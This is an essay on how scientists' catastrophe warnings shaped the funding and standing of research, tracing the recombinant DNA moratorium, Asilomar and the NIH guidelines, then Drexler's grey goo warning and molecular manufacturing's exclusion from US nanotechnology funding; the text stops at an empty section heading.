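# How scientists' catastrophe warnings changed the funding and standing of new technologies

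## What a catastrophe warning can do to a research field

A catastrophe warning is a public statement by scientists or engineers that a line of research could cause harm on a very large scale. Molecular biologists gave one in 1974 about recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Later warnings concerned particle colliders, machines that would build products molecule by molecule, experiments that could make a virus more dangerous, mirror-image bacteria, and artificial intelligence. Where governments pay for the research, a warning can affect whether the work goes ahead and under what rules. It can also affect how other scientists regard the people who do the work.

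Catastrophe warnings have had very different effects on research fields. Biologists working with recombinant DNA feared that their own experiments might create new pathogens, and a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop some of the experiments. The research group AI Impacts notes in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (2023) that biologists kept to the pause even though they disagreed about it. In 1975, the Asilomar conference replaced the pause with strict guidelines. The research resumed, and recombinant DNA became the basis of the biotechnology industry.

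Twelve years after the biologists' warning, the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. He expected enormous benefits from molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products with machines that place molecules exactly where a design calls for them. He also warned of "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the living world. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced how these ideas helped bring about the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which the US government launched in 2000 to coordinate federal nanotechnology research. Scientists then took over the word "nanotechnology" and marginalised Drexler's circle. Some years into the programme, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of its billions had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

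It is unclear how much, if at all, the wording of the biologists' and Drexler's warnings contributed to their different results, because the two cases differ in many other ways. Berg's group had already joined DNA from a virus to DNA from a bacterium in 1972, while Drexler had designs but had not built a machine. Berg was also a leading figure in the field that had to act, whereas most scientists who had heard of Drexler's ideas considered them science fiction.

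A research line is a set of experiments or designs with a common aim, which funders can support or exclude as a unit. It is usually much smaller than a field. Molecular manufacturing, for example, is a research line within the field of nanotechnology. People who warn of a catastrophe tend to have a research line in mind, but the public tends to hear the name of the field. The legal scholar Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), lists nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence among the technologies whose single name covers very different activities. If the debate is about the name, rules written for everything under that name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

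A line of research has legitimacy when other scientists, funders and lawmakers accept it as proper science worth supporting. These groups do not always agree. Drexler testified on molecular manufacturing at a congressional hearing in 1992, when few scientists took the idea seriously. Bold claims can also win legitimacy. Selin, in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), argues that speculative promises helped make nanotechnology respectable because defining the field by size alone was not exciting.

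A moratorium is a halt to some kind of research, usually meant to be temporary. Scientists can agree on one among themselves, as the biologists did, or a government can impose one by refusing to fund the research.

### How public research money is steered

In the United States, several groups decide how public research money is spent. Congress passes a statute to create a programme and fix its scope. Agencies define the subject, invite proposals and attach conditions to the grants. Panels of other scientists (peer reviewers) judge which proposals deserve the money. A catastrophe warning can change a decision at any of these steps, though some changes are much easier to see than others.

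Statutes provide the best record of these changes, because anyone can compare the versions of a bill. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to spread his ideas, complained in Nanotechnology Now that an earlier version of the 2003 US nanotechnology bill had called for a study of atom-by-atom manufacture, and that "entrenched interests" had deleted it. Peterson had a stake in the matter, and the deletion doesn't establish anyone's motive, but it does show when the change happened.

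A field's official definition can also affect who gets funded, though less visibly. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Drexler's circle had used the word to mean molecular manufacturing. The size-based definition does not exclude molecular manufacturing, but it lets chemists, physicists and materials scientists apply for the same money under the same name. Agencies can therefore spend the whole budget on other work without publicly rejecting Drexler's designs. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) treat whose research counts as nanotechnology as a political question, with consequences for funding and legislation.

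A funder can use grant conditions to regulate the laboratories it supports, without a new law. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, still applies guidelines that descend from the 1970s warning. NIH's *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires an organisation that takes NIH money for this kind of work to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, including those that NIH does not fund. The organisation must also keep a standing biosafety committee to review the experiments. If it breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its awards, or require prior approval for every such project there.

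Peer review leaves the least evidence, because reviewers' comments are normally confidential and a reviewer who finds an idea embarrassing can give it a low score without saying why. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, remarked that the National Science Foundation adopts standards to ensure that "some physicists but no psychics get funded". Researchers learn what review panels like, and some never apply. It can therefore be very hard to tell whether a line of research has no grants because funders rejected it or because nobody submitted a good proposal.

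### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say that a warning "backfired" can mean at least four different things.

One possible effect of a catastrophe warning is a public backlash, in which people outside the field turn against the research. They may write to newspapers, sue, or press their representatives to stop it. A field can face a backlash without losing funding. In 1999, press reports that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth alarmed members of the public. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger, and the collider began operating the following year.

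Sometimes the people who gave a warning later retract it, saying that the danger was smaller than they had thought or does not exist. Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had "overestimated the risks", but he still defended their caution as sensible given how little data they had. A retraction may well help the research, even if it hurts the reputation of the person who makes it.

Regulation means binding rules on how researchers do the work, or on whether they may do it at all. Such rules hurt some laboratories, but they can also protect a line of research, because funders can point to an agreed safety standard when lawmakers are worried. Recombinant DNA research has continued for decades with the NIH guidelines in place.

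Funders exclude a line of research from funding when they support neighbouring work but not that line. This can happen without public anger, a rule or an admission of error, and it can be accidental.

The four can cause one another, which is partly why they are hard to tell apart. The most awkward combination is exclusion by people who fear a backlash that never comes. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, made roughly this complaint about the coalition behind US nanotechnology funding, which he thought distrusted the promise of molecular manufacturing and feared public concern about its dangers. If Drexler was right, the warning cost him funding even though a search for protesters would find none. But fear inside an agency is much harder to document than a protest outside one, and Drexler was not a neutral witness.

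### Boundary work

Gieryn's paper on boundary work helps explain why scientists might want to distance themselves from a line of research. Boundary work is the effort by members of a field to define who and what counts as real science, and to keep others out. Gieryn found scientists doing it for three purposes: to take over territory from rival professions, to keep authority and resources away from rivals who also call themselves scientists, and to protect their independence by blaming others for bad consequences.

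In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, for example, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Until about 1820, their leading local advocate, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that the theory was too vague to test and that its supporters appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the School of Arts or form a section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists later adopted a few phrenological ideas but still excluded Combe.

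The anatomists were protecting their jobs, and they were also right about phrenology. Evidence that scientists did boundary work against someone therefore doesn't prove that they treated a good idea unfairly, and Gieryn explicitly declined to accuse them of bad faith.

A catastrophe warning gives scientists in related research a new motive to distance themselves from the danger. If the public associates it with a name they share, their own grants are at risk. The easiest defence is to say that the dangerous thing is fantasy and not part of the field, but this defence is weaker if they have been using the fantasy's appeal to win support. Granqvist and Laurila found that in the late 1990s, nanotechnology's scientific advocates used futurist language to excite politicians while rejecting the idea of self-copying machines that came with it. This left the new field more exposed to outside interference.

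### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is a separate difficulty. The standard account comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his original 1980 statement. Early on, when society can still control a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Cars are the usual example. When Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s that exhaust fumes were producing the smog in Los Angeles, millions of people already owned cars and an industry depended on selling them.

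A catastrophe warning is an attempt to act while control is still easy, so those who give it have little evidence. Parson argues that dangers from research itself, as opposed to products already on sale, are an extreme case of this. Knowledge is at its weakest because the experiment may be the first of its kind, but control is unusually strong because public agencies hold the money and the researchers form small networks in which most people know each other. Parson's examples are recombinant DNA, colliders and the gain-of-function experiments that made dangerous influenza viruses spread more easily among mammals. He considers the handling of these risks a success, but with the large reservation that the safety assessments may have been closer to ritual than to knowledge, and humanity may just have been lucky.

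If a few agencies can stop a dangerous research line early, they can stop a harmless one just as easily, and on equally thin evidence. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can later correct. By that standard, a moratorium with a review date or a grant condition that an agency can relax looks better than excluding the research from funding. Laboratories under a grant condition keep producing results, which may show that the condition is too strict, while an unfunded research line produces nothing that could change a funder's mind.

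### Questions for each case

The same six questions apply to all the warnings.

- Who gave the warning, and what standing did they have with the scientists who would need to act on it?
- What did they ask for? Berg's committee asked for a halt to particular experiments. Other people who warn want rules, or more research on safety, or only attention.
- How far off was the danger? Berg's committee was worried about experiments that laboratories could do at once, while Drexler's machines did not exist.
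- What happened to the money and to the standing of the research line, and did the two move together?
- How did the forecast fare? The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that there was no danger, especially where people took precautions.
- What else could explain the outcome?

A warning sounds different to colleagues depending on how far off the danger is. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* counts action as early if it begins at least fifteen years before the expected event. The physicist Leó Szilárd comes close to meeting that definition. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the bomb, and tried to keep it secret because it could be used in explosives. Most other scientists took little interest for at least five years. Colleagues' indifference to a distant danger is therefore a poor guide to whether the danger is real, though many distant dangers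 have also failed to arrive.

Popular versions of these stories most often skip the last question on the list. In *Narratives for Nanotech* (2004), the anthropologist Toumey asked how people choose one story from the past over another when they predict the reception of a new technology. Often they choose the one that suits a position they already hold. For example, they can cite Asilomar to argue that researchers should speak up, or grey goo to argue that they should keep quiet.

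Even in the grey goo case, funders may have had little to exclude because nobody had a convincing experiment to propose, whether or not there was a warning. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* accepts that Keiper's and Drexler's complaints about back-room politics may be true, but doubts that a lack of funding explains why the experiments weren't done.

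## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium, strict rules and their relaxation

The recombinant DNA warning began with a dispute about one planned experiment. In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was learning to join DNA from SV40, a small monkey virus, to a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Berg wanted to know whether the virus could carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would make many copies of them. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz hoped to use the copies to study how SV40 causes tumours and how mammalian cells control their genes.

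Colleagues worried about combining this virus with this bacterium. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, while *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. An escaped bacterium might settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Nobody could say how likely this was. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, notes that some batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40. At a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, specialists reviewed the evidence and saw no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received the vaccine.

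Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to other scientists he could not be certain his own staff were safe. In autumn 1971 he decided not to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Mertz gave up the project too, though safety was not her only reason. She had taken a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that covered the social uses of genetic engineering, and she thought society, not scientists, should decide whether to develop it. The later conference dealt with Pollack's worry about safety, but its agenda did not include Mertz's concern about who should decide.

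### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

Berg could settle the matter privately in 1971 because very few people knew how to join DNA from different species. In 1972, Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco leaves cut DNA with ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. The next year, Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen used the enzyme to join two plasmids, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. The method was now easy enough for many ordinary laboratories to use.

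Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards, and the participants voted the next morning to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which *Science* published that September, Singer and Söll wrote that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop work.

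The Academy turned to Berg. By then researchers were telephoning him for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked them about the dangers, he found they had not thought about them. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) also describes how another of Berg's students had worked with Boyer and Cohen, without Berg's knowledge, to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Berg and six others met at MIT in April 1974 and decided to ask for a pause.

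The Berg letter appeared in July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, where the bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

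They asked colleagues to weigh carefully, but not to stop, experiments that joined other animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

This was a much smaller request than a halt to recombinant DNA research, and the planned meeting gave it a likely end date. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that Berg's committee kept the list short partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. Everyone seems to have complied, although nobody enforced the pause. The bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss stopped experiments already under way. Others complied but objected. A misprint in *Nature* led the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson to think that the committee had banned his long-standing research, and he wished that the statement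 had been "presented less pompously".

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 molecular biologists, chosen by Berg, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The question was how to restart the research safely, and few people there argued for giving it up. The organisers had three working groups prepare proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms.

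The plasmid group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, and many listeners disliked it. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. The virus group thought that existing precautions for moderate-risk cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report in which he asked researchers to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group accepted much of his argument.

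Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the idea that did most to end the deadlock. Until then the discussion had mainly been about physical containment, which uses equipment and procedures to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Brenner argued for adding biological containment, the use of bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on people avoiding mistakes. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

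On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and that they and their institutions could be liable if anyone was hurt. Berg later recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked through the night on a statement that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own level of containment, and set aside a few as too dangerous to do. Berg had hoped to avoid formal votes, but participants insisted on them. Only four or five people, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, opposed the statement as a whole.

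The size of the majority may overstate the agreement. Grace reports a claim, based on what Cohen and Boyer said later, that some scientists were afraid to vote as they believed. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote. Even so, NIH's new advisory committee adopted it the day after the conference as interim rules for federally supported US laboratories.

European scientists helped shape these rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in both the European and American guidelines. British officials had already set up their own inquiry in response to the Berg letter.

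### The NIH guidelines

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, for each class of experiment. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains the levels roughly as follows.

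| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the whole laboratory than outside, so that air flows in |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
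| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

NIH required stricter containment for DNA that was thought to be more dangerous. "Shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up an organism's whole DNA and put the pieces into bacteria, ranked high because a piece might contain an unknown virus or a harmful gene. DNA from mammals caused more concern than DNA from simpler animals because it seemed more likely to carry something that could infect people. A laboratory could sometimes trade one kind of containment for the other. For shotgun experiments with primate DNA, NIH accepted either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

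These rankings had little evidence behind them. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, calls the containment levels in one of the Asilomar proposals arbitrary, and points out that the experiments most likely to supply the missing facts were the restricted ones. NIH therefore included a procedure for amending the rules, which proved very important.

The guidelines applied to most laboratories because they were conditions of NIH grants, and NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research. NIH could not impose these conditions on companies that did not take its money. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines anyway, often more rigorously than universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. Universities complied less consistently, including during the race to produce insulin.

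### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would settle the matter, but a public dispute broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, shows that the dispute started inside Harvard. Several of its biologists objected to the laboratory, and scientists who shared their concern invited a city councillor to a review of the plan. A cover story in a local newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

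Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years over land, parking and jobs, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard. He also represented people who lived next to factories and laboratories and had seldom had a say in where those were located. His hearings began on the day NIH issued its guidelines. He asked in the press whether scientists might produce an incurable disease or a monster, but in the hearings he also asked more practical questions, such as why a P3 laboratory belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

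In the summer of 1976, the Cambridge city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and reported in January 1977. On its advice, the council banned work that needed P4 containment, made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and required further precautions, such as health monitoring for laboratory staff. The molecular biologist David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, complained to MIT that the city now forbade research that NIH allowed. Harvard's researchers had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

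This backlash had several sources besides the Berg letter. Vellucci had his own reasons to confront Harvard, activist scientists had been warning about genetic engineering since 1969, and the film *The Andromeda Strain* had given the public a vivid picture of a laboratory plague. But the letter made the alarm harder to dismiss. When a company applied to do recombinant DNA work in neighbouring Somerville in 1981, a local alderman reminded its scientists that people of their own background had found the research frightening only a few years before.

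Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed requiring strict adherence to the NIH guidelines, with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violations. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission of 11 members, most of them non-scientists, to license and regulate laboratories. This would have been a larger change than new safety rules, because scientists would have lost control of the decisions. Berg, who was by then spending much of his time at hearings, told Congress that such laws would discourage young scientists from entering the field.

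No bill passed. Scientists lobbied hard, and Kennedy eventually withdrew support from his own bill. Lawmakers also had an alternative, since NIH already regulated most of the research through its grants. Grace reports that Berg later explained it differently, saying that people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technique could make money. All of these probably mattered, and so did a change in expert opinion. By 1977, several scientists who had called for caution were saying that the danger was much smaller than they had feared.

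### Why scientists changed their minds

Watson was the first to change his mind. At Asilomar, seven months after signing the Berg letter, he called for an end to the pause without the restrictions the plasmid group had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks, but that had been equally true when he signed. In 1977 he called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He seems to have reconsidered how scientists should act without evidence, rather than found new evidence.

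Roy Curtiss's change of mind is more informative about the science, because he had been one of the most cautious people in the debate and had done experiments on the point at issue. In August 1974 he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing that some of the restrictions should be tighter. His laboratory then set out to build the weakened strain of K-12 needed for biological containment, so he had to study closely how these bacteria survive and pass on their plasmids. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into the approved strains posed no danger to people, except perhaps to an extremely careless laboratory worker.

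In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic, and they thought it could not. A bacterium needs many traits at once to infect people and spread between them, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. Some of this evidence was available much earlier. Anderson and a British colleague had presented data at Asilomar on how rarely K-12 passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report included similar calculations. Fredrickson says the debate at Asilomar moved too fast for people to absorb this evidence. Most of the people there were also not experts on epidemics, which suggests that a conference with more such experts might have set milder rules from the start.

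In February 1978 Berg drafted a public revision of his own letter, but he never published it. He wrote that researchers had done more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA "with no indication of harm to humans or the environment", and that the earlier fears now looked exaggerated. The draft was partly political, since Berg also argued in it that Congress should not legislate. The other reversals in 1977, which came while scientists were fighting the bills, were also political to some extent. This is a reason to look at the evidence as well as the scientists' statements.

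### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the most direct test of the original fear. For a sensitive test of whether bacteria could pass a tumour virus to an animal, they chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in young rodents. Working in a P4 laboratory, their group put the virus's DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, using both plasmids and a virus that infects bacteria. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection and checked for antibodies to polyoma, which would show that the virus had infected the mice.

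The group published its main results in *Science* in 1979. Mice that swallowed the live bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations did infect mice when injected, in particular those that carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, but they were far less infectious than the ordinary virus. Putting this virus's DNA into bacteria therefore made it less dangerous.

Critics disputed how much the tests proved. Grist, in a magazine article sympathetic to the historian Susan Wright, quotes the transcript of a meeting where scientists planned risk experiments. One participant said that using known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but would be politically unwise. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to Wright, some test animals got tumours, but NIH announced in 1979 that the research was perfectly safe.

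The transcript is good evidence that political motives affected the choice of experiments, but it doesn't show that the results were wrong. The published papers report infections from injected material, which makes it hard to believe the charge that researchers hid unfavorable results. The stronger criticism is that tests of one virus in one weakened strain of bacteria can't show the risks of every possible combination. NIH could reasonably use the polyoma results to relax the rules for similar experiments, but the results didn't justify a general claim of perfect safety.

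### How the rules came down

NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for experiments with *E. coli*. Biologists had the new evidence about K-12, and they had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot edit out. A random piece of human or animal DNA was therefore much less likely to work inside a bacterium than people had assumed in 1975. In January 1980, NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

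The guidelines now place few limits on most experiments, but NIH still makes them a condition of its grants. The statement in Distillations that they became non-mandatory in 1981 therefore can't be quite right. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that good high schools were by then teaching the technique.

They also report that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Precautions can explain little of this record, because most of the experiments took place after NIH had lifted the strict containment rules. The record is therefore strong evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work was never very dangerous. Grace similarly describes the accidental dangers that worried the conference as close to non-existent.

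Whether the scientists should have known this in 1974 is a different question. Berg still defended the caution in 2007, but Grace found that scientists still disagree about it. Grace also notes that a person can sensibly ask for precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely. It is also unclear how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger, because the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

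### What the caution cost

The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it can't have delayed the field much. The guidelines were a greater burden, because laboratories had to build or borrow expensive facilities and researchers had to wait for NIH to approve weakened bacteria and plasmids before using them.

In the late 1970s, three groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, Howard Goodman's at the University of California, San Francisco, and Boyer's, which worked with Genentech, the company he had co-founded in 1976. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Because of the rules in Cambridge, Gilbert took his experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre.

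In early 1977, Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's group, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that he believed NIH had cleared, but NIH had not yet certified it. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the bacteria before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at about this time wrote that it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Grace's finding that people widely followed the guidelines may be true overall, but competition was already weakening compliance within a year of their publication.

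Boyer avoided the strictest rules by using an artificial insulin gene, which contained no unknown pieces of human or viral DNA. In February 1977 he arranged for two chemists at the City of Hope hospital in California, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build it. Riggs later confirmed that the controversy had influenced the plan. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have done so first.

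This account convincingly explains why Genentech chose its method, but it does not show that patients waited longer for insulin. The rules slowed two competitors and led the third to a technique that worked. The clearest losses were to individuals. Mertz might have been the first person to clone a gene, but she and Berg held back, and Cohen and Boyer developed the method with other DNA instead.

### Patents and companies

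Stanford applied for a patent on that method in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the Berg letter. Some of their colleagues were angry that Stanford was seeking to own a technique while its scientists were telling others to go slowly, and that two scientists who had co-written the key papers were not on the application. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Stanford later said it would use its licences to make companies obey the NIH guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that patenting did much to regulate anyone.

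None of this held back investment for long. The US Patent Office accepted most of Stanford's claims about the process in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and a year later Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson. By the start of 1980, NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Genentech sold shares to the public that October, and their price immediately doubled. On the same day, Berg learned that he had won a Nobel Prize.

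The Berg letter clearly did not ruin the field's funding or legitimacy, but showing that it helped is much harder. The money would probably have come without the letter, because recombinant DNA was useful to almost every kind of biologist, including those who reviewed grants, and investors could see products they might sell. The letter may instead have affected how much political resistance the field met.

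Scheffler's study of the Boston area gives the best evidence that regulation itself could attract companies. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, one of its investors warned against Cambridge because of the local rules. Biogen went there anyway to be near Harvard and MIT. One of its executives also argued that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over the research, while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. Biogen then helped the city revise its ordinance. Another new company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, but residents there wanted to ban the work. After more trouble in Boston, it too moved to Cambridge.

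By 2024, ninety communities in the area had rules of their own, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules were not the main reason for the cluster, since the universities were already there. In California, some companies looked for towns with lenient rules, and the industry grew there too. But the Massachusetts cases show that a company may prefer strict, predictable rules to having no rules when new ones could be imposed at any moment.

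### Trust, alarm and who was left out

The scientists who organised Asilomar came to believe their openness had protected the field. Berg told Grace that the public trusted scientists more because they had raised the problem themselves and accepted limits on their own work. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that public debate had helped build support for a measured approach and that the country had avoided restrictive national legislation. Baltimore thinks things would have been "a lot worse" if they had said nothing.

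Watson thought almost the opposite, that the scientists had frightened the public for no reason and brought the threat of legislation on themselves. The sequence of events partly supports him, because Congress took up the subject only after the scientists had publicised it. Berg wrote to a senator in 1977 that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and he declined to answer when a television interviewer asked that year whether he regretted speaking out. His confidence that it had been worthwhile came after the bills had failed.

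No one can know what would have happened without the Berg letter, but Watson's account seems incomplete. Pollack, Mertz and the activists at Harvard and MIT already knew about the experiments, and some of them would surely have spoken up. If they had done so while leading biologists stayed silent, the public might reasonably have suspected a cover-up. The letter probably made the political fight start sooner and grow larger, but it also meant that NIH had working rules before Congress considered its own.

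Historians have made a different objection, that the organisers kept most of society out of the decision. Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose class had influenced Mertz, but decided against it after he proposed to discuss the technology's social uses. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Yi adds that the organisers left commercial interests out of the discussion just as these were becoming important.

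Berg and Singer replied that the organisers had limited the subjects deliberately, because they had only a few days and the more distant applications were too speculative to discuss usefully. This is a reasonable point, since a conference that also tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering would probably not have produced laboratory rules in that time. But the limited agenda doesn't explain the choice of participants. Nearly everyone who voted stood to benefit if the research continued, and Grace found that the scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

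Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return, rather than the rules it produced. Scientists have drawn on that model many times since, and some have again held back their own research, most recently over mirror life. The Cambridge review board is a test of the usual defence of this model, which is that outsiders would not understand the science or would stop it out of fear. The board's members were residents with no stake in the research, and their mayor had talked of monsters, but after months of study they let nearly all of it go ahead.

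## Molecular manufacturing: from grey goo to exclusion from the US programme

K. Eric Drexler warned of a much more distant danger than the Berg letter did. He believed engineers would eventually learn to build molecular machines, and he wanted people to start thinking about the risks early.

Drexler first made the technical case for molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that people might one day arrange individual atoms, and Drexler proposed a way to do it. According to a Foresight Institute history of his ideas, he wanted engineers to start by redesigning proteins to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. They would then use these proteins as tools to build better tools, and after several generations they would have machines that could make almost any molecular structure.

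Living cells were Drexler's best evidence for molecular manufacturing. They contain molecular machines that follow instructions and build complicated products, so such machines are clearly possible. But this doesn't show that people can build very different machines, out of harder materials, that make things no cell can make.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler presented the idea to general readers. He called a machine that could build things atom by atom an assembler, and an assembler that could copy itself a replicator. Copying was central to the plan because one assembler would be far too slow. At a million atoms per second, it would need more than a billion years to build a gram of diamond. Trillions of assemblers could do useful work, and the obvious way to get that many was to have them build each other, but this ability to copy was also the source of the danger.

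In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, Drexler used known physics and chemistry to work out what molecular machines could do if someone built them. He called this approach exploratory engineering. It can show that a design breaks no law of nature, but not that anyone will find a practical way to make it.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had included a worst case in the 1986 book because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer or an end to dependence on oil, that they would ignore the risks. The warning took up only two paragraphs and a footnote (Nanowerk, *Gray Goo*), though an article in *Omni* magazine brought the idea to more readers, also in 1986.

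Berg's committee had asked for a moratorium, but Drexler thought local bans would only drive the work underground or abroad. He instead suggested sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium.

### The doubling arithmetic

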